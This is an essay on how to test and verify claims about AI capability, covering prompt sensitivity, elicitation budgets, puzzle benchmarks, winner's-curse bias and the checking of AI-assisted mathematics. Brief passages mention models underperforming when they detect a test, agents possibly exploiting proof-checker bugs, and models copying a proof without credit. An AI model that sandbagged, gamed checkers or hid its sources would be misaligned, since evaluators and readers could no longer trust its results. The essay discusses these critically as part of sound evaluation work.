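Those errors were also concentrated in relatively few families, with near-perfect results on the rest. If Astra had independently had a 97.8% chance of getting each answer right, it would have completed about 70% of families without error (0.978¹⁶), but it completed 92.4%. Rojas (2026) warns in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks because small error rates compound. At 97% accuracy, that would happen after 23 steps if errors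 were independent. If they cluster as Astra's did, some long tasks would nearly always succeed and others would fail often, so a buyer learns more from finding out which kinds of step go wrong. On this exam, mistakes in perceiving pictures accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text.

The exam deliberately concentrates on weak spots, so a skeptic can't treat 7.6% as Astra's failure rate on easy questions in general, even in families of four. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries, and if reviewers thought a failure by a leading model would look absurd. The confidence intervals account for clustering by resampling whole families 10,000 times. With only 136 families, the standard error on Astra's score could be as large as 2.3 points, so a gap of two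 or three points between models may well be chance.

The human comparison is incomplete. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly and that the raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt, below the leading models' single-try scores. To find out whether people are more reliable than Astra, testers would have to give them whole families and score them by the same all-or-nothing rule. People remember their last answer, so repeating the same prompt four times would be awkward, but they could answer each of the four variations once.

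## Deciding how hard to try before saying a model cannot do something

If a model fails a task on a hundred runs with one prompt, a booster can still say that a better prompt would have worked. Elicitation means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance, and the verdict can depend on how much of it a tester does. No result can refute "it can do this" if boosters may blame every failure on weak elicitation. But failure on one naive prompt is too little evidence for "it cannot do this", because almost any model fails at something when the prompt is bad. The tester has to stop somewhere between these extremes, and choosing where is easier with a rough idea of how much prompts usually affect performance.

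### How much the wording matters

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's performance changes when a tester rewords a prompt but keeps its meaning. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues showed that even adding or removing punctuation could affect a model's score. In *POSIX* (2024), Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues complained that companies often announced new models without any analysis of prompt sensitivity.

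Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured it in two ways. They put the questions from six benchmarks to seven models in 12 different wordings. For each model they took the standard deviation of its 12 scores, which is large if the score depends on the wording. They also ranked the models under each wording and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*K*(*K*² − 1)),

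where *K* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI games, labelling the answer options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the order of four open models.

Much of this variation came from the scoring method. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The usual scoring method compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options instead of checking a written answer. These probabilities can shift with the format even when the model would have written the right answer. When another language model checked the written answers against the key, the standard deviation fell to half a point, and the average rank correlation among the four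 open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark whose scoring program could already recognize equivalent expressions, the program and the language model gave almost the same result.

Results still depended somewhat on wording after the scoring was fixed. Human annotators marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 wordings. For a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%. The averages stay steady because gains on some questions cancel losses on others, as they did when Meincke and colleagues compared "Please" with "I order you". They also found that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt, although removing the instruction on answer format did lower scores. Poor wording is therefore a reasonable explanation for a single failure in a screenshot, but a weak one for a low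 average over many questions.

Popular prompting tricks don't have a strong record either. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) tested five techniques on six models, using 750 hand-checked questions. Earlier researchers had reported an average gain of about 36% from "Let's think step by step". Here the average gain was zero, and on one benchmark the phrase lowered a Llama model's score by 11 points. Telling the model that it was an expert raised scores by a statistically insignificant 1%. Repeating the question helped only the two Llama models. Newer models often reason step by step without being asked, which may partly explain these results, but GPT-3.5 often didn't, and it gained nothing either.

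These models date from 2025 or earlier, and comparable measurements for the leading models of late 2026 are scarce. GPT-6.2 Astra's strong record on the question families of Humanity's First Exam suggests that rewording an easy question rarely causes it to fail. That record is weaker evidence about hard questions, where older models were most sensitive to rewording.

### Apple's four puzzles

Elicitation includes much more than wording, and a dispute over four puzzles shows how much the rest can matter. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The team, at Apple, wanted problems that it could make larger without changing the rules:

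- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves *n* disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk moves at a time, and no disk may sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checkers Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into the one empty square or jumping over a checker of the other color. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
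- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack.

The models had to write out every move themselves, without running code. A simulator checked the moves, and one illegal move meant failure. Each model made 25 attempts at each size and could use up to 64,000 tokens.

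On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both scored zero on large ones. Accuracy in Tower of Hanoi collapsed at around eight disks, which take 255 moves, while accuracy in River Crossing had mostly collapsed at three pairs, which take only 11. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including a solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference.

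Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general reasoning beyond a certain complexity, and that current approaches might be facing "fundamental barriers". Some skeptics made stronger claims, as in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM.

### Which objections succeed

Alex Lawsen replied within days with a comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen argued that the experiment had mistaken practical limits for failures of reasoning.

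One such limit was the length of the answer. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens, but a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000, which is more than the models could write. The Apple team dropped the sizes above 12 from its revised paper. But an 8-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain the collapse there. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models choose to stop early, citing one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That may explain some incomplete answers, but not the illegal moves, the first of which typically came around move 40 or 50 in 8-disk solutions.

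Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection about length in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and began each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at about eight disks, though they ran only ten trials per size. When two copies of the model worked together in a dialogue, they struggled from four disks upward and often moved disks back and forth without finishing. The objection therefore holds only for the largest towers.

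The objection about River Crossing is correct for six or more pairs. The boat held three people, which makes the puzzle impossible with more than five pairs, so the models scored zero on puzzles that have no solution. Lawsen added that the models were losing marks for correctly recognizing that these puzzles were impossible, but showed no answer in which a model did so. The revised paper leaves out the impossible sizes, though it attributes the change to a shift in the "puzzle dynamics". Its main defense is that the models had mostly failed by three pairs, which is solvable.

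That defense holds for the models the Apple team tested, but not for reasoning models in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble whenever the boat held two or four people, even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Solving the 100-pair puzzle is less impressive than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across, a pair at a time, in 197 crossings. No such simple routine exists for four or five pairs with a boat for three, and on those puzzles the model used the most tokens and succeeded least. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how hard the puzzle is.

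Lawsen also found that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, even though the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution can be much harder than finding just any valid one. The prompt in the revised paper no longer asks for the shortest.

The most debated objection was that the models should have been allowed to write a program. When Lawsen asked several of them for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, they were nearly always right, in under 5,000 tokens. He admitted he had run too few trials for firm statistics. The Apple team replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that allowing them would be like letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand.

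Both sides have a point, because they are defending different claims. Lawsen's result supports the claim that these models could solve Tower of Hanoi by writing a program. It is weak evidence of reasoning, since the program is a textbook exercise, and it doesn't show that the models could carry out 255 moves without one. The essay in Communications of the ACM is harder to defend. It concedes that many people also fail with eight disks, but answers that people invented computers to do such tedious work. If models are expected to be as accurate as a computer, they should be allowed to use one.

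The finding that supplying an algorithm didn't help is also weaker than it looks. The Tower of Hanoi prompt gave the exact steps, so failure there does show trouble carrying them out. The Checkers Jumping prompt gave a search procedure that tries moves and backs out of dead ends. The model still had to find the solution, so this didn't test whether it could follow prescribed steps.

### Collapse or accumulated slips

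A model's success rate can fall from nearly 100% to nearly zero over a few disks even if it reasons just as well at every size. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, and one bad move ruins the answer. If the model gets each move right with probability *p* and its slips are independent, it completes *L* moves with probability *p*ᴸ, so even a small chance of a slip on each move can produce a steep fall.

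Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple formula fits real results badly, because a model's errors are related to one another. They proposed instead that small inaccuracies build up over a long task until they push the output onto a wrong token. Their formula depends on the length of the task, *c*, and on two numbers fitted to the data. One is a noise rate, *r*, and the other is roughly the number of wrong directions in which the output can drift. If there are two such directions, the formula reduces to

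accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)).

The table shows what each formula predicts for a model that solves half of all 8-disk puzzles.

| Disks | Moves | Independent slips | Accumulating inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 84% | almost 100% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 25% | 16% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% | 4% |

Errors have longer to build up at eight disks, which makes the last column look like a collapse. Raju and Netrapalli tested three models on eight tasks, including Tower of Hanoi, using about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case. This fit doesn't prove that the models reason properly, but it does make a sudden drop poor evidence that they don't. The formula can't easily explain a failure on an 11-move River Crossing puzzle.

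### The same puzzles in 2026

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the Apple test to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They again report high accuracy on small puzzles and abrupt declines, often of more than 50%, on larger ones. They assumed that accuracy would decline gradually if a model was genuinely reasoning and abruptly if it was pattern matching. But they also give the formula *p*ᴸ and note that it produces a sharp collapse, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

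Some of the old objections also apply to their method. They counted a misplaced bracket as a failure, whereas the Apple team had filtered out answers in the wrong format. They also set a token limit that was high enough for the easier levels and did not raise it for the harder ones. Some of the decline may therefore come from formatting errors or the token limit.

Researchers at Apple itself and the Swiss university EPFL ran a more informative test. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the best strategy for Checkers Jumping, so they only had to carry it out. In one set-up, the model saw only the current position and gave one move, then started afresh with the next position. In another, it answered each step several times and the researchers used the most common move.

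The puzzle takes 255 moves with 15 checkers of each color, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 never solved it at that size in 50 runs with either set-up. It got certain steps wrong more than half the time, so voting tended to confirm the mistake. Pushkin and Abbé then added a look-ahead for steps where the model's answers disagreed. They asked it for the next eight moves at once, starting from the current position and the one before, and counted votes for the disputed move until one option led by three. A bad move often causes a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it.

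With this set-up, GPT-5.2 succeeded every time with 15 checkers of each color and 80% of the time with 17, where both simpler methods had scored zero. By the usual calculation, 50 failures in a row put the success rate below about 6%, but that bound applies only to the set-up that failed.

Other researchers had already gone further with Tower of Hanoi, whose individual steps are easier. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) had each model call handle one move, discarded answers that looked unreliable, and chose each move by vote. Their system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. A model working alone would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of doing the same.

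These results count against a fundamental barrier, at least for carrying out long plans. They don't show that a model could do the same in a single answer, because the surrounding software split up the work and counted the votes. GPT-5.2 was also running at low reasoning effort, and newer models have since replaced it. Finding any limits that remain at the sizes people tested would require scores on these puzzles from the strongest models of late 2026.

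### Setting an elicitation budget

GPT-5.2's jump from zero to 100% is the booster's best argument for more elicitation. To give the search an end, both sides can agree in advance how much effort the claim deserves:

1. They fix an elicitation budget, which covers hours of work, spending on model calls, and the tools the system may use.
2. The party asserting the ability supplies the prompts and the harness. That party has the strongest reason to do it well, and can't blame someone else's prompt afterwards.
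3. That party tunes the set-up on practice tasks from the same task population, and never sees the test tasks.
4. It hands over one final set-up, and someone else runs it once on the test tasks. Only that score counts.

Suppose a booster claims that a model can solve Checkers Jumping with 15 checkers of each color at least half the time, without running code. The two sides might allow 40 hours and $2,000, and vary the starting positions so that memorizing one solution wouldn't be enough. The booster could use the time to develop something like the look-ahead method. The skeptic could inspect the final prompt for leaked answers, but couldn't replace it with a worse one. They would also agree beforehand whether the model may write a program, so that nobody could reopen that argument after seeing the score.

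If the set-up fails, the skeptic has shown that a motivated expert with 40 hours and $2,000 couldn't get the model to pass. This claim is narrower than "the model cannot do it", but a later success with a larger budget wouldn't make it false. The booster may try again with a new budget and new test tasks, as long as the first failure stays in the record.

How hard testers should try depends on who will rely on the answer. A company choosing software for busy staff may care most about how well a model performs with an ordinary prompt and no tuning. A government that wants to know whether a model could help criminals attack computer networks should have testers try much harder, because criminals will keep trying after a prompt fails. Testers can also report the untuned score beside the tuned one to show how much performance a casual user would miss.

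Trying many random wordings is a poor substitute for skilled work. If 30 prompts drawn at random from a collection all fail, probably fewer than 10% of the prompts in that collection would work. But a collection of reworded questions wouldn't include the look-ahead method. A model may also underperform when it detects a test, so even extensive effort can't rule out a hidden ability.

### When the best prompt is only the luckiest

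Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a booster tries 20 equally good prompts and measures each with a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is about the error for a model that scores 70% on 230 questions. Some prompts will score above the true rate by luck, and the booster will choose the highest.

If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the largest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The best prompt's score is therefore too high by about 1.87 × 3 = 5.6 points. The inflation grows with the number of prompts:

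| Equally good prompts tried | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points |

A skeptic who reports the worst score from the same 20 prompts will report a score about 5.6 points too low. Someone who reports the best score could publish a result 11 points higher for the same model, also from real data, even if all 20 prompts were equally good.

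Testers usually try every prompt on the same questions, so the scores share part of their error. An easy set of questions raises all 20 scores together and doesn't affect which prompt scores highest. If the correlation between the errors is *ρ*, the inflation in the best score is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). If *ρ* were 0.75, the inflation would be 2.8 points instead of 5.6.

Real prompts also differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead may be genuine. If the prompts' true scores have a standard deviation of τ and the independent measurement errors have a standard deviation of σ, the share of the lead that should remain on a retest is about τ²/(τ² + σ²). Hua and colleagues found that, with better scoring, the standard deviation across prompt wordings on ARC-Challenge was typically about one point or less. With τ = 1 and σ = 3, only a tenth of the lead would remain. Set-ups that change how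 the system works, such as the look-ahead method, can differ by far more, so their gains are much less likely to be luck.

Reporting only the best of several prompts can be misleading. The EmotionPrompt paper reported a relative improvement of 115% from adding phrases such as "This is very important to my career" to prompts. Vaugrante and colleagues found that this figure came from choosing the best of 11 emotional phrases. In the original data, the average improvement across all 11 was 4.4% on the same group of tasks and 2.6% across all the benchmarks.

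The final test in the budget procedure removes this bias because it uses new tasks, and luck on the practice tasks doesn't carry over to them. A booster can therefore try 20 or 2,000 prompts on the practice tasks. The bias returns if the booster sees the final score, adjusts the prompt and runs the same test again.

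## Keeping records that a doubter can check

A fair test can still fail to convince people who weren't there. Most people who argue about AI see only a screenshot or a pasted chat, and a doubter can reasonably ask what is missing from it.

### What a pasted chat leaves out

A screenshot of a correct answer doesn't show the earlier messages, which may have given the answer away. It also doesn't show the attempts the user discarded or the stored memory that some chatbots carry from one conversation to the next. It may not even show what the model wrote, because anyone can edit a web page's text in their browser before taking the screenshot.

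Honest users also leave out details of how they got a result. In December 2025, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price began giving GPT-5.2 unsolved mathematics problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), they noticed that the model made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make each problem sound easier than it was. Price would then paste a solution into a fresh chat, ask the model to check it, and repeat this until the solution seemed to hold up. Someone who saw only the last chat could think that the model had solved the problem on its first attempt. A skeptic who tried the same problem without the special wording might see the model fail and wrongly suspect that Price had made the story up.

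### Mossel's four demands

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel argued in *The Refutability Gap* (2026) that claims of language models reasoning their way to new science are not rigorous, because they fail Popper's requirement that a scientific claim be refutable. Outsiders cannot search the training data, so they can't tell whether a "discovery" was already in it. Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat the experiment. Researchers seldom publish their conversations with the model, which would show who supplied the ideas. They also seldom report failed attempts, or what the same people could have done in the same time without AI.

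In a June revision, *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026), Mossel adds that models often reproduce other people's arguments without credit. A user asks whether a result is new, the model replies that it found nothing by searching, and the user declares it new in good faith. For any discovery that people attribute to an AI system, he wants the public to have:

- the code that trained the model
- the full training data, in searchable form
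- the model itself, including its weights
- the transcript of prompts and responses that led to the discovery.

Mossel thinks the data matter most and the transcript is the easiest to provide. No major commercial model comes with its training data, though IBM has released the data, training procedure and weights for its Granite models.

Popper's requirement, however, concerns what a claim rules out, and the claim that a model's proof is new rules out any earlier copy. A single copy found in a library would refute it, whether or not the company has published its training data. Secrecy mainly prevents confirmation, because outsiders can't show that the data contained no copy. It also makes it hard to refute a skeptic who answers any success with "it must have been in there somewhere". Even a searchable archive might not refute that reply, because, as Mossel himself points out, a result could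 be in the data in another language or formulation.

His complaint about missing transcripts is stronger. Without transcripts, nobody can refute "the model did it alone" or "the mathematician did the hard part". But his demands don't quite match his complaints. He objects to unreported failures, yet a transcript of the work that led to a discovery can leave out those failures. The training code might help explain how a model acquired an ability, but few claims that the model has the ability depend on the code.

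| Claim | What would test it | Which of Mossel's demands it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is correct | The proof | None |
| Nobody had published it before | A search of the literature | None, though searchable data would help |
| The model didn't copy it | The training data and a log of what the model looked up, or evidence that there was no answer to copy | Data and transcript |
| Nobody gave the model the main idea | Every chat that fed into the result, with any stored memory | Transcript |
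| Other people can repeat the result | Access to the same fixed version of the model | Model |
| The model often succeeds, or does so cheaply | Every attempt, including the failures, with its cost | More than the four provide |

### When a date can replace the training data

A model can't have memorized an answer that nobody had found by the time its training ended. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) relies on this. Its benchmark consists of 68 hard problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, none of which had a known solution in August 2026. As people publish solutions, Epoch can compare later models on only the problems that were still unsolved when their training ended. The models also work offline with a fixed collection of papers, since a model with web access could look up a newly published answer.

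Dates deal with most of Mossel's worry about copied answers, provided the developer states the cutoff correctly and counts any later training. The answer must also not have existed anywhere, and experts may be unaware of one that did. Even with a reliable date, the model may have adapted something similar, such as the proof of a related theorem. Adapting proofs is a real ability that mathematicians use all the time, but it is a smaller feat than inventing the argument.

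### Ten "unsolved" problems with published solutions

In October 2025, OpenAI staff mistook existing solutions to mathematical problems for new ones. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists more than a thousand of Erdős's problems and marks each as open or solved. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

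Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reported. GPT-5 had found existing publications that solved the problems. The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post.

The skeptic Marcus noted in *Erdosgate* that people had misunderstood "found a solution". The phrase can mean working out an answer or coming across one, and Weil's "previously unsolved" wrongly indicated the first. Some critics also overstated their case. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "regurgitated" answers from the internet "as its own". According to Bloom, GPT-5 had found references, so the false claim of originality seems to have come from people describing its work. The episode is decent evidence that GPT-5 can find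 papers the keeper of the list had missed, which is a useful ability.

Weil's claim was about a public list, so the person who kept the list could check it and correct him without a transcript or training data. Posting GPT-5's replies would presumably have prevented the mistake, because readers would have seen the references in them.

Barreto and Price made a similar mistake that Christmas, when Barreto announced that a language model had solved Problem 333 on its own. Within hours, another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone to search the literature harder. On January 4 the pair had a solution to Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Quanta Magazine also describes a better way to report such work, used that January by a team led by Google DeepMind. The team ran Gemini on 700 problems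 marked open and reported solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine more, whereas Weil's way of counting would have listed all thirteen as solved.

### First Proof and its sealed answers

A mathematician who has just solved a problem and told nobody can supply a question with no published answer. Eleven mathematicians used this idea in February 2026 in a project called First Proof. *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI* (Howlett, 2026) described them as frustrated by companies that claimed to have proved results without showing how.

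Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, posed ten questions from their own research, each with a proof of roughly five pages or less. They posted the encrypted answers online and released them on February 13, about a week after the questions. Encryption hid the answers from the models, and posting them early fixed them before any submissions came in. This can't be done with an unsolved problem, because nobody knows whether it has a short answer, or any answer. *The Ramanujan Challenge For AI* (2026) later used both kinds of question. Its authors had unpublished proofs for one set of formulas and had checked another set only numerically.

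The secrecy wasn't perfect, because the group had tried about 20 questions on Google's and OpenAI's models to choose which to use. They turned off the setting that shares data for training, but noted that Google keeps such data for three days and OpenAI for 30. The tests exposed the questions but not the mathematicians' own proofs.

Anyone could enter, with any system. The organizers asked for complete transcripts but did not require them, and set no formal grading scheme. OpenAI wrote that it had run its model "with limited human supervision" and had sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked fruitful. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, on the blog Silicon Reckoner, objected that such help was strictly against the rules, and quoted a news report that several submissions seemed to come from weeklong dialogues that mathematicians had checked. The organizers had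 wanted to measure what AI could do alone, but they later wrote that they had not enforced any rules in this round.

OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the help. But its description doesn't let a reader judge how much the help mattered, since choosing which failed strategy to retry can take expertise. The model was also still in training, so different attempts may have used different versions. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that the organizers found some solutions nearly impossible to check. Participants settled correctness as best they could in an online discussion.

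### First Proof's second attempt

In the next round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organizers ran every test themselves. They copied each team's code onto a fresh rented machine, gave it ten new problems, and let it run for up to 24 hours with no further human input. They accepted only systems built on models that the public could use, and published the code, logs, solutions, referee reports and costs. Before the test, they screened the problems on models whose providers agreed to retain no data.

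Thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions at a meeting at Harvard. At least two referees judged each solution, which was labelled with a random animal name so that they didn't know which system had written it. The four systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university harnesses. Between them they got passing grades on seven of the ten problems, while Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best single system passed six or seven. One system solved a problem about random processes by a new route that impressed the referees. None made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

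Readers can use the records to check several excuses. The Princeton team said that software faults had corrupted its run, and readers can look for those faults in the logs. The records also include costs. The harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, cost $4,799 to run on the ten problems and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117, although both used the same underlying model.

Even if a problem's answer is unpublished, a system may be able to solve it by adapting published work, as happened with Problem 2. Richard Schwartz had adapted the problem from a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had already published. He wrote beforehand that an AI would have to invent its own proof or recognize his paper as relevant and translate it. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his paper. One followed it almost line by line in places, down to the labels B, T, D and H, without citing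 it. Referees said a journal would probably reject a human author for this.

Mossel's charge of plagiarism is fair in this case. The referees knew the paper, so they could establish the plagiarism without the training data. Translating a proof into a different setting also takes more than memory, as Schwartz had recognized in advance. Under the grading rules, a correct solution passed however bad its citations were. Someone who thinks a pass should require proper credit would count fewer than seven passes.

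The organizers invited the public to try a few more problems starting June 17, and this time asked for a full transcript and a record of the resources used. They planned a third formal round for August to October.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

The solutions needed all this refereeing because they were written in ordinary mathematical prose. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, and almost nobody could have refereed it. It is written in Lean, a language for writing proofs in steps small enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules.

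A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. They had checked four things:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people got it to do so, and all obtained the same exported proof.
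3. The code proves that statement. Someone could hide a changed definition in 17 million lines and prove something easier, so two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
4. Every step is valid. Several checkers, written independently in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. This mattered because AI models had become good at finding bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike during the year in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, and a worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to, but he still wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Con-leche accepted Alpöge's proof.

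The theorem is proved, and nobody has to trust Alpöge or Anthropic to know that. Mossel's four items would not make it more certain. There is no serious doubt that the proof is new either, because mathematicians had been looking for one since 1859.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) offers a template for capability claims: AI tools will accomplish some research tasks at some expense, with some human supervision, at some success rate, and at some level of correctness and quality. The Lean check fills in only the level of correctness.

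The main evidence on supervision is Alpöge's own note, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Alpöge writes that he had the pair working on combining two ideas from a simpler setting and guided them to the right analogous situation in the full problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with a decisive suggestion about how long a chain of constructions should be. His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16.

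Anyone who says that AI proved the Riemann Hypothesis alone contradicts Levent Alpöge, who worked with it. But in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) writes that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have done it alone. The evidence doesn't establish that either, because a success with guidance doesn't show that the guidance was necessary. To test this, someone would have to give Claude the same problem and a comparable budget, but no guidance. A transcript would at least show how specific Alpöge's suggestions were, but he does not appear to have published one.

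Alpöge does not appear to have said how many approaches failed. Grey Enlightenment (2026) observed in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* that he had not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a prose version of the claimed proof ran past 250,000 pages, that Alpöge chose not to publish it, and that he says he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

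Epoch AI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much the failures can matter. In the official test, Astra had one attempt at each of the 68 Erdős problems, with a limit of $300 per problem, and solved two. Epoch then made many more attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, which it reported separately and said were not a benchmark score. Altogether, Astra solved five problems, and the cheapest successful attempts at those five cost $1,586 in total. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, including 172 attempts at problems that Astra never solved. If a company published only the five best transcripts, readers would see real proofs but not the other attempts, which made up more than 99% of the cost.

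Formal proofs also aren't available for most claims about AI. Even in mathematics, they can be far harder to produce than the original argument. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in May 2026, its prose proof was 18 pages long, and the later formal proof in Lean was 1.2 million lines. A model that fails to write a Lean proof may still have found the right idea.

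### Ways to authenticate a transcript

For everything that a computer can't check, the record itself needs protection from alteration and selective reporting.

| Tool | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| A share link hosted by the AI company | The company's servers hold this conversation | Other chats, discarded attempts, or memory that the link leaves out |
| A full log | Who supplied each idea, and which tools the model used | That nobody edited the log or left out other sessions |
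| A hash published in advance | The file existed by that date and hasn't changed since | That the contents are true |
| A signed output | The holder of the signing key vouched for exactly this text | That the model, rather than the user, thought of it |
| An outsider who runs or watches the test | What happened during the test | What happened before it |

A share link is harder to fake than a screenshot, but people can mistake the company's web address for its approval. APO Initiative's *Lean 4 Formalization of APO-RH Proven Results* (2026), a document about work on the Riemann hypothesis, is hosted on Anthropic's claude.ai site and lists 17 theorems as verified. A notice at the top reads, "Content is user-generated and unverified." A link also won't convince a doubter who suspects the company, because the company controls the page.

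A full log can show that no person supplied the key step, but it can't establish how the model found it. Many models write out their reasoning, and that text may not describe how they reached the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes work from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory in which replacing a model's correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text did not hurt its performance on a formal task. With an open-weight model, a doubter can also replay the log, provided the tester recorded the seed and the software makes runs repeatable.

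A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The standard function SHA-256 turns any file into a 256-bit number, and changing one character changes the number completely. There is no known practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A skeptic who has written 50 test questions can therefore post the hash today and the questions after the test, and anyone can hash the questions to confirm that they are the same. If the file is short enough to guess, such as a "yes" or "no", readers could hash both possibilities and see which one matches. To prevent this, the author adds a long random string before hashing and reveals it with the answer.

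Hashes can also protect a series of runs. If *H* is the hash function, the tester computes

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, record of run *i*)

and publishes each *h*ᵢ as soon as run *i* ends. Nobody can later delete or rewrite run 17 without changing every hash from the 17th onward. But the chain can't reveal runs that the tester never entered, and a forger can hash a forgery. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, illustrates the proper use. His hash of the exported statement matched one that another group had published, which showed that both had the same file. It took other checks to show that the file stated the right theorem.

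A digital signature shows who vouches for a text. The company signs the text with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. To be of much use here, the signature would have to cover the prompt, any stored memory, the model version and the time as well as the answer. Otherwise a user could paste in a human proof, tell the model to repeat it, and get a valid signature on the result.

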